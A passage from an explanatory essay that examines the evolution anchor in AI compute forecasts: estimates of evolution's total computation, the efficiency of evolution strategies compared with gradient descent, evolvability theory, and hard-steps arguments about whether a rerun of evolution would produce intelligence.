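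These ceilings don't follow from sunlight and human efficiency alone. A billion years of sunlight is 4×10^33 joules, which would power 2×10^47 FLOP at the brain's 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. This is more than three million times Ahuja and Schmidt's figure. The calculation for the whole body gives 4×10^46 FLOP, more than two million times theirs. They must have made another large reduction that they don't list in their report. They mention that the atmosphere reflects or absorbs about half of sunlight, but this accounts for only a factor of two.

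Counting only the energy that reaches nervous systems gives a reduction of about the right size. Suppose life captures between 0.1% and 1% of sunlight, and this energy is distributed in proportion to mass. By Kurian's figures, animals account for 2 billion of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, and brains make up about 1% of an animal's mass. Nervous systems would then receive enough energy for between 7×10^39 and 7×10^40 FLOP, a range that includes both of Ahuja and Schmidt's ceilings.

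This may not be how they reached their figures. If it is, their calculation measures the same thing as Cotra's but starts from energy instead of the number of animals. That would make it a useful check on her estimate, but not an upper bound on all the computation evolution performed, because it would leave out bodies, plants and microbes.

### Why an energy bound does not limit a simulation

Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that even a correct energy bound would not show that 10^45 FLOP is enough to rerun evolution, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

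Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but most of what happens in nature does not erase any. The atoms in a leaf vibrate and collide without using up energy, while a computer that tracks them has to do arithmetic for each one. At 300 K, all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power at most about 4×10^37 bit erasures per second. Updating each of the 3×10^41 atoms in living things once a second would take several thousand times as many operations. If each operation erases at least one bit, a computer powered by all that sunlight could not track these atoms in real time.

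In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert drew a related distinction between doing what a brain does and copying how it works. He accepted, as a first rough calculation, that a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second, and he expected the true number to be much lower. That would limit the computation needed to do what a brain does by some other method. Copying the brain's workings could take much more, because the brain carries out some operations directly through its chemistry, and these may be hard to reproduce on a silicon chip.

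Silicon chips also use more energy than biological systems for the same work. Wolpert estimated that they use seven or eight orders of magnitude more energy than Landauer's limit. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, use about two orders of magnitude more than the limit. The Santa Fe Institute estimates that life as a whole does orders of magnitude more computation per unit of energy than supercomputers.

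Winfield conjectures that simulating a complex system always takes more energy than the system itself uses. His main example is a simulated nervous system the size of a nematode's, which uses about 9 joules per hour, compared with 0.004 for a real animal weighing one milligram. The simulation therefore uses about 2,000 times as much energy, and the real gap is probably wider because *C. elegans* weighs only a few micrograms. The example is good evidence about energy but weaker evidence about FLOP, since much of the gap comes from inefficient chips rather than extra arithmetic.

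Winfield also estimated the energy needed to evolve an AI system as capable as a human. He multiplied the number of generations by the population size and the energy needed to test one candidate, which he put at 10^17 joules for a human-sized brain. He used a factor of one million to cover generations, populations, competing species and failed attempts, which gave a total of about 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate. He called that factor very optimistic, and it is small compared with Cotra's total, which is enough computation for 10^17 human lives.

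### The totals compared

The table separates estimates of what evolution did from estimates of what a rerun would compute. Cotra's count serves as both. Nearly all of the totals are above 10^35 FLOP. Ho and Erdil write in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a training run beyond that point would probably require radically different hardware.

| Estimate | Total operations | What it counts | What it describes |
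|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield, lower limit | About 10^35 | Food energy of seven ancestral species, at a human body's efficiency | What evolution did |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, ceilings | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 | Solar energy at human efficiency, after a further reduction of more than a million | What evolution did |
| Cotra | 10^41 | Activity of all animals' neurons | Both |
| Cotra's neurons with Kokotajlo's world | 1.4×10^41 | Neurons, plus a graphics card for every 10-metre square | What a rerun would compute |
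| Winfield, upper limit | 3×10^44 | Solar energy available to life, at a brain's efficiency | What evolution did |
| Erdil | 10^45 | Solar energy, after reductions from Landauer's limit | What evolution did |
| A graphics card for every nematode | 10^48 | Game-quality surroundings for 10^21 worms | What a rerun would compute |
| Landenmark and colleagues, over 10^16 seconds | At most 10^55 | Every base of DNA, read 30 times a second | What evolution did |
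| Kurian | 7×10^58 (given as 10^60) | The most that protein fibres in complex cells could do | What life had the physical capacity to do |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | 10^60 (given as 10^70) | One operation per second for each of 10^44 atoms | What a rerun would compute, though presented as what evolution did |

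## How efficient natural selection is as a search method

An estimate of evolution's total computation indicates how much computation AI training would need only if human methods achieve about as much per operation as natural selection did. Cotra's evolution anchor assumes this. Most critics of the assumption think human methods achieve more per operation, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Experiments partly support the critics, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the task and on what the search starts with.

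### One score per life, or a direction for every parameter

Natural selection gets very little information from each animal, because an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which of its genes helped. Selection can separate a good gene from the bad ones that accompany it only across many animals with different combinations of genes. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates from a single test how slightly changing each parameter would affect the result.

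Suppose a model has ten parameters and a developer can see only its score. To estimate how each parameter affects the score, the developer could test the unaltered model, then test it again with each parameter slightly raised in turn, for a total of eleven tests. A forward and backward pass gives the same ten answers for about as much arithmetic as three tests. With a billion parameters, the developer would need a billion and one tests, but a forward and backward pass would still take about as much arithmetic as three.

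Changing all the parameters at once doesn't avoid this problem. Programs that use evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1960s, make N copies of a model and add small random changes to every parameter in each copy. They then score the copies and move the original by a weighted average of the changes, towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculated how far one such step moves a model with d parameters, assuming that the score rises steadily in one direction:

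useful movement = α

sideways movement = α × √((d − 1)/N)

Here α is the step size. Every random change has a small part that lies along the useful direction, and weighting by score makes these parts add up. The rest of each change is unrelated to the score, so averaging partly cancels it out.

| Parameters | Sideways movement per unit of useful movement, with 30 copies | Copies needed to make the two equal |
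|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 9,999 |
| 1 million | 180 | About 1 million |
| 7 billion | 15,000 | About 7 billion |

The number of tests needed for an equally accurate step therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the same scaling applied to natural selection over the 3 billion base pairs of the human genome, gradient descent would need about nine orders of magnitude less computation, which would lower Cotra's total to about 10^32 FLOP. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how to compute a gradient through the growth of a brain from its genes, and the number of parameters that matter may be far smaller than the total.

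### Why the relevant number may be much smaller

Sideways movement does no harm if it leaves the score unchanged, so only the directions in which the score changes noticeably matter. In a trained model, there can be few of these. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tuned a language model by adjusting only 200 numbers, which they projected at random into the full set of parameters. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, this gave 90% of the performance of tuning all the parameters. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, in which researchers taught a model mathematical reasoning by updating only 13 parameters. By Dailey and colleagues' formula, 30 copies would produce 2.6 units of sideways movement for each unit of useful movement in 200 dimensions, but only 0.6 in 13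 dimensions.

Both cases began with a model that gradient descent had already trained on a lot of text. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that this pretraining reduces the number of dimensions that fine-tuning needs. Evolution had no pretrained model to start from, so the small numbers may not apply to a search that begins with a network of a few dozen neurons.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more pessimistic about the same geometry. It proves that, unless the population is enormous, nearly every random change to a very large model is almost at a right angle to the useful direction. It also shows that the irrelevant movement accumulates, and calls direct evolution strategies "ineffective and unstable" for large language models. However, if the useful direction stays the same, T steps produce T times as much progress as one step but only √T times as much irrelevant movement. For 7 billion parameters and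 30 copies, the ratio of irrelevant movement to progress falls from 15,000 after one step to about 680 after 500. The method can therefore work only if the model tolerates a lot of irrelevant movement.

### Tests on games and language models

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) reported the first large test of evolution strategies on deep networks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and makes those that lead to reward more likely. On most of the Atari video games tested, evolution strategies matched an established reinforcement learning method after using 3 to 10 times as much experience. Each unit of experience took about a third of the computation, because there was no backward pass, so the total computation was between one and about three times as much. Later papers disagree about the population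 size in this test. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 10,000, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives it as at most 1,440.

The penalty was small partly because reinforcement learning also has little information to work with. Its gradient shows how to make an action more likely, but only the eventual score shows whether the action was good. Qiu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which the amount of search needed grows with the square of the number of parameters when searching over parameters, and with the fourth power of the task's length when searching over actions. Blind perturbation therefore compares better with reinforcement learning as the wait for a score gets longer. This matters for the evolution anchor, which Cotra intended for abilities that natural selection could test only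 over long periods.

Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to train seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, although researchers had long assumed that the method could not handle billions of parameters. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each step used only 30 altered copies of the model, and the settings were the same for every model. Qiu and colleagues gave two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, the same number of scored puzzles and tuned their settings separately for each model. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning never got it above 0.5%.

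Sarkar and colleagues got more mixed results with a version that makes large populations practical. They restricted each copy's changes to a simple mathematical form, so a graphics processor could score many copies almost as fast as it ran the unaltered model. Their method trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 35% accuracy on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. The two methods performed about equally well with a different family of models.

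All these language models had already learned most of what they knew by gradient descent. Training a model from scratch is a fairer test of selection, and Sarkar and colleagues did this too. Their small model predicted text one character at a time, and they varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a model trained by gradient descent with the same amount of text per step, but it took about 180 times as much processor time. The two models also had different designs, and the evolved one used 8-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers.

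Processor time probably understates the difference in arithmetic. Each step used 16 passages of text. If every copy processed one of them, the largest population made about 65,000 times as many forward passes as the gradient-trained model. Allowing for the backward pass, that is roughly 20,000 times as much arithmetic. Small batches leave much of a graphics processor idle, which could explain why the difference in hours was only 180-fold. The experiment therefore suggests that training a small model this way takes two to four orders of magnitude more computation than gradient training, though the ratio may differ for a large one.

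### What these experiments share with natural selection

Evolution strategies use random mutation, as biological evolution does, but average the changes across many altered copies. Dailey and colleagues tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles this way, testing 30 altered copies on 800 puzzles at each of 500 steps. Partway through, all 30 copies usually did worse than the model they came from, but the model kept improving. The random changes were large enough to damage every copy, yet the least damaged ones still showed which directions were better, and averaging removed some of the noise.

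The researchers also tried changes small enough for some copies to beat the original. Training was then much slower, because noise obscured the improvements. In another test, they moved the model a small distance towards only the best of the 30 copies. This worked, but not as well as averaging them all.

Natural selection can't improve a population whose offspring are all worse than their parents, because those offspring become the next generation. Evolution strategies avoid this problem because they score altered copies of a model, use the scores to update the model, and discard the copies. Their success is therefore weak evidence that natural selection is efficient. Genetic algorithms are closer to natural selection because they keep and breed the best candidates. Qiu and colleagues mention an attempt to tune about 9.5 million parameters of a language model with a genetic algorithm, which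 did worse than a standard form of gradient descent.

The population a search needs also depends on the kind of score it uses. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to explain why some researchers succeed with a population of one while others need about 30. The small populations had used a continuous score, based on how much probability a model gives to the right answer. The larger ones had used scores that only marked answers right or wrong. With those scores, two copies of a model often get the same number of answers right, and comparing them then doesn't show which is better. Cho and Han found that a common way of rescaling the scores made this problem worse, so part of the apparent need for large populations came from the implementation. Natural selection's score is similarly coarse, since many animals leave no surviving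 offspring and most of the others leave only a few.

Selection has the advantage of needing only a score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model with a score that depends on whether its answer to a question agrees with its separate answer about whether it knows the answer. Ordinary gradient descent processes the two answers independently and can't calculate a gradient across them, so the researchers used evolution strategies.

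### Where nature wasted computation

Even a search by mutation and selection could use far less computation than evolution on Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that most selection had little to do with intelligence. A large part of it may have gone into molecular evolution, and an engineer with an electricity supply doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Even where intelligence helps animals, it has drawbacks, such as higher energy use and slower maturation. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from its ability to learn. Weak selection for intelligence slows the spread of each improvement and delays later ones that build on it.

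We have little basis for estimating how much this waste matters. If the brain received a tenth of the information that selection added, as Worden assumes, avoiding the waste would reduce the computation needed by about a factor of ten. The reduction could be much larger if most species faced almost no pressure to become more intelligent.

Cotra adds that ecology determined the size of populations. There are about 10^21 nematodes because the soil and sea floor can support that many, and a much smaller number might have found the same improvements. Fitness in nature is also very noisy, because a well-designed animal can easily die in a flood. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation that raises the average number of surviving offspring by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Such a mutation would have to arise about 50 times, on average,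 before it spread. An engineer could give every candidate the same tests and recognise the improvement much sooner. However, a noisy search works partly because populations are large, so the savings from smaller populations and cleaner tests depend on each other.

Shulman and Bostrom also mention that nature keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. This probably adds little to Cotra's total, which counts only the neurons of living animals, because an embryo that dies before its nervous system works contributes almost nothing. Natural selection also makes no use of statistical similarities between mutations, and this related weakness is likely to matter more. A program that had tested a thousand changes to one part of a design could predict which further changes were worth testing.

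Natural selection can also get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. Engineers could notice this and temporarily allow more variation, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. They could also keep each test short. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a program could judge a candidate with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a natural lifespan. For example, testing a worm for three hours instead of its full two-week lifespan would reduce the computation by a factor of about 100.

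Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding all these wastes would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These savings would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. If the search has to run even one human-like brain to adulthood, which takes about 10^24 FLOP by Cotra's estimates, the lowest figure is too low and the saving on her total could be at most 17 orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom's own total went as high as 3×10^51 FLOP, so saving 25 orders of magnitude would still leave 3×10^26.

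### Hobbhahn's case for a weight of 3%

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that Cotra gave the evolution anchor too much weight. He reasoned that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms, and that developers can skip large parts of evolution by building human knowledge into AI systems. He cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% in his best-guess version of Cotra's model, though his personal estimate, which allowed for considerations outside the model, was 5%.

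The first reason is strongest when a model gets frequent, detailed feedback, as it does when learning to predict the next word. It is weaker for long tasks with a single score at the end, where evolution strategies have sometimes matched or beaten reinforcement learning. The second reason applies to both kinds of task, because natural selection had no human text to learn from and no working design to start with.

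Hobbhahn's weights for the six anchors add up to 90%, as Cotra's do, so he kept her 10% for the possibility that training needs even more computation than the evolution anchor predicts. That possibility should also become less likely if gradient descent is much more efficient than natural selection. Keeping the 10% makes sense if it mainly represents another risk Cotra mentioned, which is that gradient descent might get stuck in poor solutions however much computation developers use.

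Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report, however, notes that evolution had to search through designs as well, whereas gradient descent usually adjusts the parameters of a design that people have chosen. Lin suggested measuring how many brain designs evolution could have explored and calculating how much computation it would take to search them all. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thought that this space was much larger than the space of 2020 algorithms, in ways nobody knows how to specify. For example, brains have complicated feedback connections, and their wiring changes during an animal's life. If developers still have to find something important in that space, comparing training methods alone will overstate their advantage over evolution.

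### Searches that use knowledge to choose the next candidate

Developers have begun to automate the search for designs, and some of their systems combine selection with a better source of mutations. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, a language model reads some of the best programs found so far and suggests edits. An automatic test scores each new program, and good ones join the collection the model works from. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which follows from a 1969 algorithm.

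AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released later in 2025, needed only about 150 to improve on the best known solution to a problem about packing circles into a square. Selection still contributed to these results, since AlphaEvolve performed clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues made the language model edit the same starting program every time.

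These numbers count candidates, not the operations needed to produce them. A random mutation takes almost no computation to produce, but a language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2×10^14 FLOP to write a thousand words or word fragments. By Cotra's figures, that is as much as 20,000 worms perform in their lives. The extra computation is still worthwhile if random edits almost never produce a better program, as is usually the case with computer code. The comparison also leaves out the computation used to train the language model and the human work behind its training text. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence for Hobbhahn's point about human knowledge, but it provides little evidence about how efficient selection would be without that knowledge.

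*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports an automated search for a learning rule, the procedure by which a program changes itself in response to experience. This is closer to evolution's own task. Many agents played video games and learned by a rule that a separate neural network supplied. The researchers used gradients to adjust that network so that the agents would learn better. The resulting rule outperformed rules designed by people on 57 Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. Finding the best version took about 600 million steps of play per game, equivalent to three standard experiments.

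This partly answers Byrnes, who expected automated searches for learning algorithms to be very slow because each edit would require a new training run. Oh and colleagues could improve the rule repeatedly while the agents were still learning, whereas natural selection had to wait for animals to reproduce. But people had already chosen the general form of the rule and the games, and nobody knows whether the same approach could find the learning algorithm of a human brain.

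### What selection can learn in principle

Selection could be worse than other methods in a more basic way if there are things it can't find in any reasonable time. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed a mathematical theory of this in *Evolvability* (2009). In Valiant's model, an organism meets conditions that consist of n yes-or-no facts, and each condition has an ideal response, either +1 or −1. The organism's fitness is its average agreement with the ideal:

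fitness = average of (ideal response × actual response)

A fitness of 1 means the organism always responds correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and each meets a limited number of conditions. Selection keeps a mutant that does measurably better than its parent or, if there is none, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a set of ideal behaviours evolvable if this process can get as close to perfect fitness as required while the numbers of generations, mutants and conditions grow no faster than a fixed power of n and of the accuracy required.

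In this model, selection depends only on average performance, whereas an ordinary learning algorithm can use the correct answer to each example. Vitaly Feldman proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that evolvable behaviours are exactly those that a learner could find if its only information were how closely each guess agrees with the correct answers on average.

The restriction makes some simple problems infeasible for selection. Suppose the correct response depends on whether an odd or even number of facts in some hidden group are true. If all combinations of true and false facts are equally likely, every wrong guess about the group gives the correct response exactly half the time, however close the guess is to being right. Selection therefore has no partial success to build on. With 100 facts there are about 10^30 possible groups, and selection would have to try a large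 share of them. A program that can examine individual examples can treat them as equations and find the group from slightly more than 100 examples.

Gradient descent usually fails on this problem too, because its gradients are also averages over examples. The theory therefore doesn't show that gradient descent can find broad classes of solutions that selection can't. It also leaves out differences in speed that matter a great deal in practice. A search that takes n² times as many steps as another still counts as efficient, even if n is a billion and the difference is eighteen orders of magnitude.

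Theory supports the idea that the type of score matters. Feldman proved that selection can't reliably learn rules of the form "respond only if all of these facts are true" in every environment if fitness depends only on whether responses are right or wrong. Selection can learn a broader class of rules, including these, if organisms can give graded responses and fitness depends on the size of their errors.

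### Why artificial evolution tends to stall

In Valiant's model, selection works toward a fixed goal, but life on Earth also kept producing new kinds of organism for hundreds of millions of years. Programs that imitate evolution have not done this. In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, in which small programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, inside a computer's memory. The first program had 80 instructions. Soon parasites evolved that had only 45 and used their neighbours' instructions to copy themselves, and then hosts evolved that resisted them. Later, fundamentally new kinds of program became rare. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) compared the fossil record with two other artificial systems and found that new adaptations kept accumulating only in the fossils.

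*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski et al., 2003) shows that a search can fail when intermediate steps aren't rewarded. The experiment gave self-copying programs extra running time for performing logical operations, the hardest of which compared two numbers bit by bit. This operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when it was the only one rewarded. Intelligence may have evolved through a long series of useful intermediate steps, which a programmer would have to reproduce without knowing what they were.

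Artificial evolution may also start with a poor way of translating genes into designs. Shulman and Bostrom note that Baum thought some of the genome's helpful organisation evolved before nervous systems. Cotra's count leaves out the about three billion years of evolution before the first neurons. A program with a cruder genetic code could therefore perform 10^41 FLOP of fitness tests and still get stuck.

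The experiments that stalled were extremely small by comparison. Lenski and colleagues used populations of 3,600 programs, and larger or more varied artificial worlds might keep producing new designs for much longer. But if a search has stopped because its environment offers nothing new to adapt to, running it for longer won't help. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats 10^41 FLOP as the most computation that repeating evolution could take. It matters less to developers who train networks by gradient descent, because they don't rely on an artificial world to keep producing new designs.

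## Whether a second run of evolution would produce intelligence

Even a simulation that reproduced everything important about life on Earth might not produce intelligence, because evolution's one known success could have been lucky. The estimate of 10^41 FLOP is an upper bound only if a second run of that size would probably succeed. If each run had a one in ten chance, a developer would need 22 runs, or about 2×10^42 FLOP, for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If each run had a one in a trillion chance, a success would take 10^53 FLOP on average.

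### What one success can show

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In the first, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the second, only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, any observers would find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have no observers. This is called an observation selection effect. Both forms of the evolutionary argument for AI depend on the second possibility being false, and the existence of humans is not enough to show that it is.

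The bias applies only to what observers need in order to exist. Humans could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding echolocation on Earth is ordinary evidence about how often it evolves. Someone who thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like Earth should now consider the 100% figure 100 times as likely as the 1% figure. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman accepts this reasoning for echolocation but calls the same inference about intelligence suspect.

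### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the bias. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they had been randomly selected from all the observers in some reference class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers exist.

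Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between SSA and SIA with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if tails. Under SSA alone, a person who doesn't know their room number should think heads and tails equally likely. If they learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they should become about 99% confident of heads, because those rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads but only 1% of people if it landed tails. With SIA, the same person starts out thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that they are in one of the first ten rooms then brings the odds back to even.

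The same rules apply to planets. Suppose a universe has a million planets with life, and someone initially thinks it equally likely that intelligence evolves on one in ten of them or on one in 100,000.

| | Easy: 1 planet in 10 | Hard: 1 planet in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with a civilisation | 100,000 | 10 |
| Civilisations that find intelligence in their own past | 100% | 100% |
| Odds under SSA | 1 | 1 |
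| Odds under SIA | 10,000 | 1 |

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not change the odds that it evolves easily, as long as the universe is big enough to contain at least one civilisation whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the same fact strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. In the extreme case it does so by a factor of about 10^1000, which would overwhelm almost any biological evidence.

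SIA would seem to preserve the ceiling, but many people find its consequences hard to accept. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that it does. SIA also doesn't show that intelligence evolves on nearly every suitable planet. Advanced civilisations might simulate enormous numbers of observers, in which case a few civilisations per galaxy could produce about as many observers as a civilisation in every solar system would. Since a galaxy has billions of stars, a second run of evolution on any one planet could still be very unlikely to produce intelligence.

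Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the estimate of whether a second run of evolution would produce intelligence depends on details of Earth's history that the selection effect does not guarantee. The most useful details are the dates of the main evolutionary transitions and the abilities of animals outside the human line.

### Why hard steps look alike

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth was within a factor of about two of the Sun's total lifetime. Biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other, so Carter saw no reason for the two periods to match. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, people would probably have found themselves on a much younger planet. If it usually took far longer than a star lasts, most planets would never produce it, and the rare successes would tend to come late. Carter thought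 the second explanation was more likely.

He proposed that the path to intelligence includes a few hard steps, transitions so improbable that they usually wouldn't happen while a planet stays habitable. On the planets that succeed, the hardest step doesn't tend to take longer than the other hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which a person has one hour to pick five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful attempt, they took 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took less time than the rest, but the other three took about as long as each other, although the last is a hundred times harder than the third. In a successful attempt, even a lock that would take a million years on average would take about as long as those three.

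The reason is that a hard step has almost the same small chance of happening in every part of the available time. If its average waiting time β is much longer than the time available, t, its chance of happening is

P ≈ t/β

A larger β makes success rarer, but doesn't make a success more likely to come late than early. Once we consider only the successes, β cancels out. A series of n hard steps then behaves like n points dropped at random on a line, which on average divide it into n + 1 equal parts. If the planet is habitable for a period T, each gap, including the one between the last step and the end of habitability, averages

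T/(n + 1)

Earth has been habitable for about 4.4 billion years and probably has about 1.1 billion left before the brightening Sun makes complex life impossible. The remaining time is a fifth of the total, which fits four hard steps best but is only weak evidence against somewhat larger numbers. With seven steps, the chance of finishing at least as early as humans did is (4.4/5.5)^7, or 21%. Carter originally suggested only one or two steps because he thought Earth would remain habitable for billions of years longer.

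The model rules out hundreds of hard steps, because the last one would then almost certainly have come much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. Luck therefore cannot have sped up evolution steadily throughout Earth's history. But a handful of steps could each have been extraordinarily lucky and still have occurred at roughly the dates we observe.

### Two readings of Earth's timeline

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, estimated how improbable up to four transitions were: the origins of life, of eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. They assumed that each transition can happen only after the previous one, and then has a constant chance of happening each year. Since nobody knows even the order of magnitude of these chances, they gave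 each order of magnitude of the average waiting time the same initial probability, from about five minutes to 10^19 years. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the transitions on Earth, correcting for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every transition happened in time.

| Transitions included | Probability that a planet's chance of success is above 1%, before using the dates | The same, after using the dates | Probability that the chance is above 1 in 10^12, after using the dates |
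|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Taken at face value, the last row would make the ceiling useless, because producing intelligence by rerunning the whole process would almost certainly take more than a trillion attempts on average. But this result depends only partly on the dates of the transitions. The dates are strong evidence against fast transitions, since a process that typically takes a million years would be unlikely to take a billion. They fit an average wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10^19 years, though, so the very small chances of success come from the assumed upper limit on the average wait. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that with four transitions, a limit of about 4 billion years on each average wait would give a 50% probability that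 the chance of success is above 10%. They consider such a low limit unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about these transitions.

Most of the improbability may also be irrelevant to AI, because three of the four transitions took place before the first neurons, and Cotra's count starts with neurons. A developer doesn't have to wait for chemicals to form a living cell, so luck at that stage doesn't affect the computation a rerun would need. That computation depends on whether the later transition to intelligence was lucky, and whether the first nervous systems happened to have an unusually good design.

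Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examined five popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. They agree that Carter's model predicts this pattern, but they offer another explanation for both the dates and why each step seems to have happened only once.

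One proposed explanation for why humans appeared so late is that the conditions they need also appeared late. The early Earth had too little oxygen for animals, for example, and geological and biological processes took billions of years to change that. Each evolutionary step might have happened fairly quickly once conditions allowed it.

A step can also look unique without being improbable, because other lineages may have taken it and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If the amoeba had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know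 about it. Alternatively, the first lineage to take a step may occupy all the available niches and prevent others from following, as humans may have done to Neanderthals.

If Mills and colleagues are right, a simulated rerun has better prospects than Earth did, because a programmer can supply oxygen from the start. Their argument shows only that a step that happened once could have been likely, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter's model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version of their model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen levels rose, and intelligence could not evolve until there were land vertebrates. This version gave more support to fast transitions, but it still put more than 60% probability on the chance of success being below one in 10^12. Much of that probability again comes from the assumed upper limit.

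### Intelligence outside the human line

Animals that are not human ancestors provide better evidence, because people would exist to study the question even if crows could not make tools. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty, which, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Octopuses use tools and have good memories. The ancestor they share with humans was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Moravec had noted that this ancestor had a primitive nerve net.

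If an ability evolves twice independently, the hard-steps model implies that it is not extremely improbable. An ability that took 300 billion years to evolve on average would have only about a one in a thousand chance of appearing again within 300 million years. The intelligence of crows, elephants and octopuses is strong evidence that evolution can get from primitive nerve nets to learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck. This development spans most of the period in Cotra's count.

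Bird intelligence is stronger evidence that a second run of evolution would produce intelligence if birds evolved it separately from mammals. The two groups share an ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. If that animal already had the circuits that support intelligence, the intelligence of crows and chimpanzees would come from a single event, which could have been very unlikely. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute over this. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten found circuits in bird brains that resembled those of the mammalian neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that the bird and mammal structures grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

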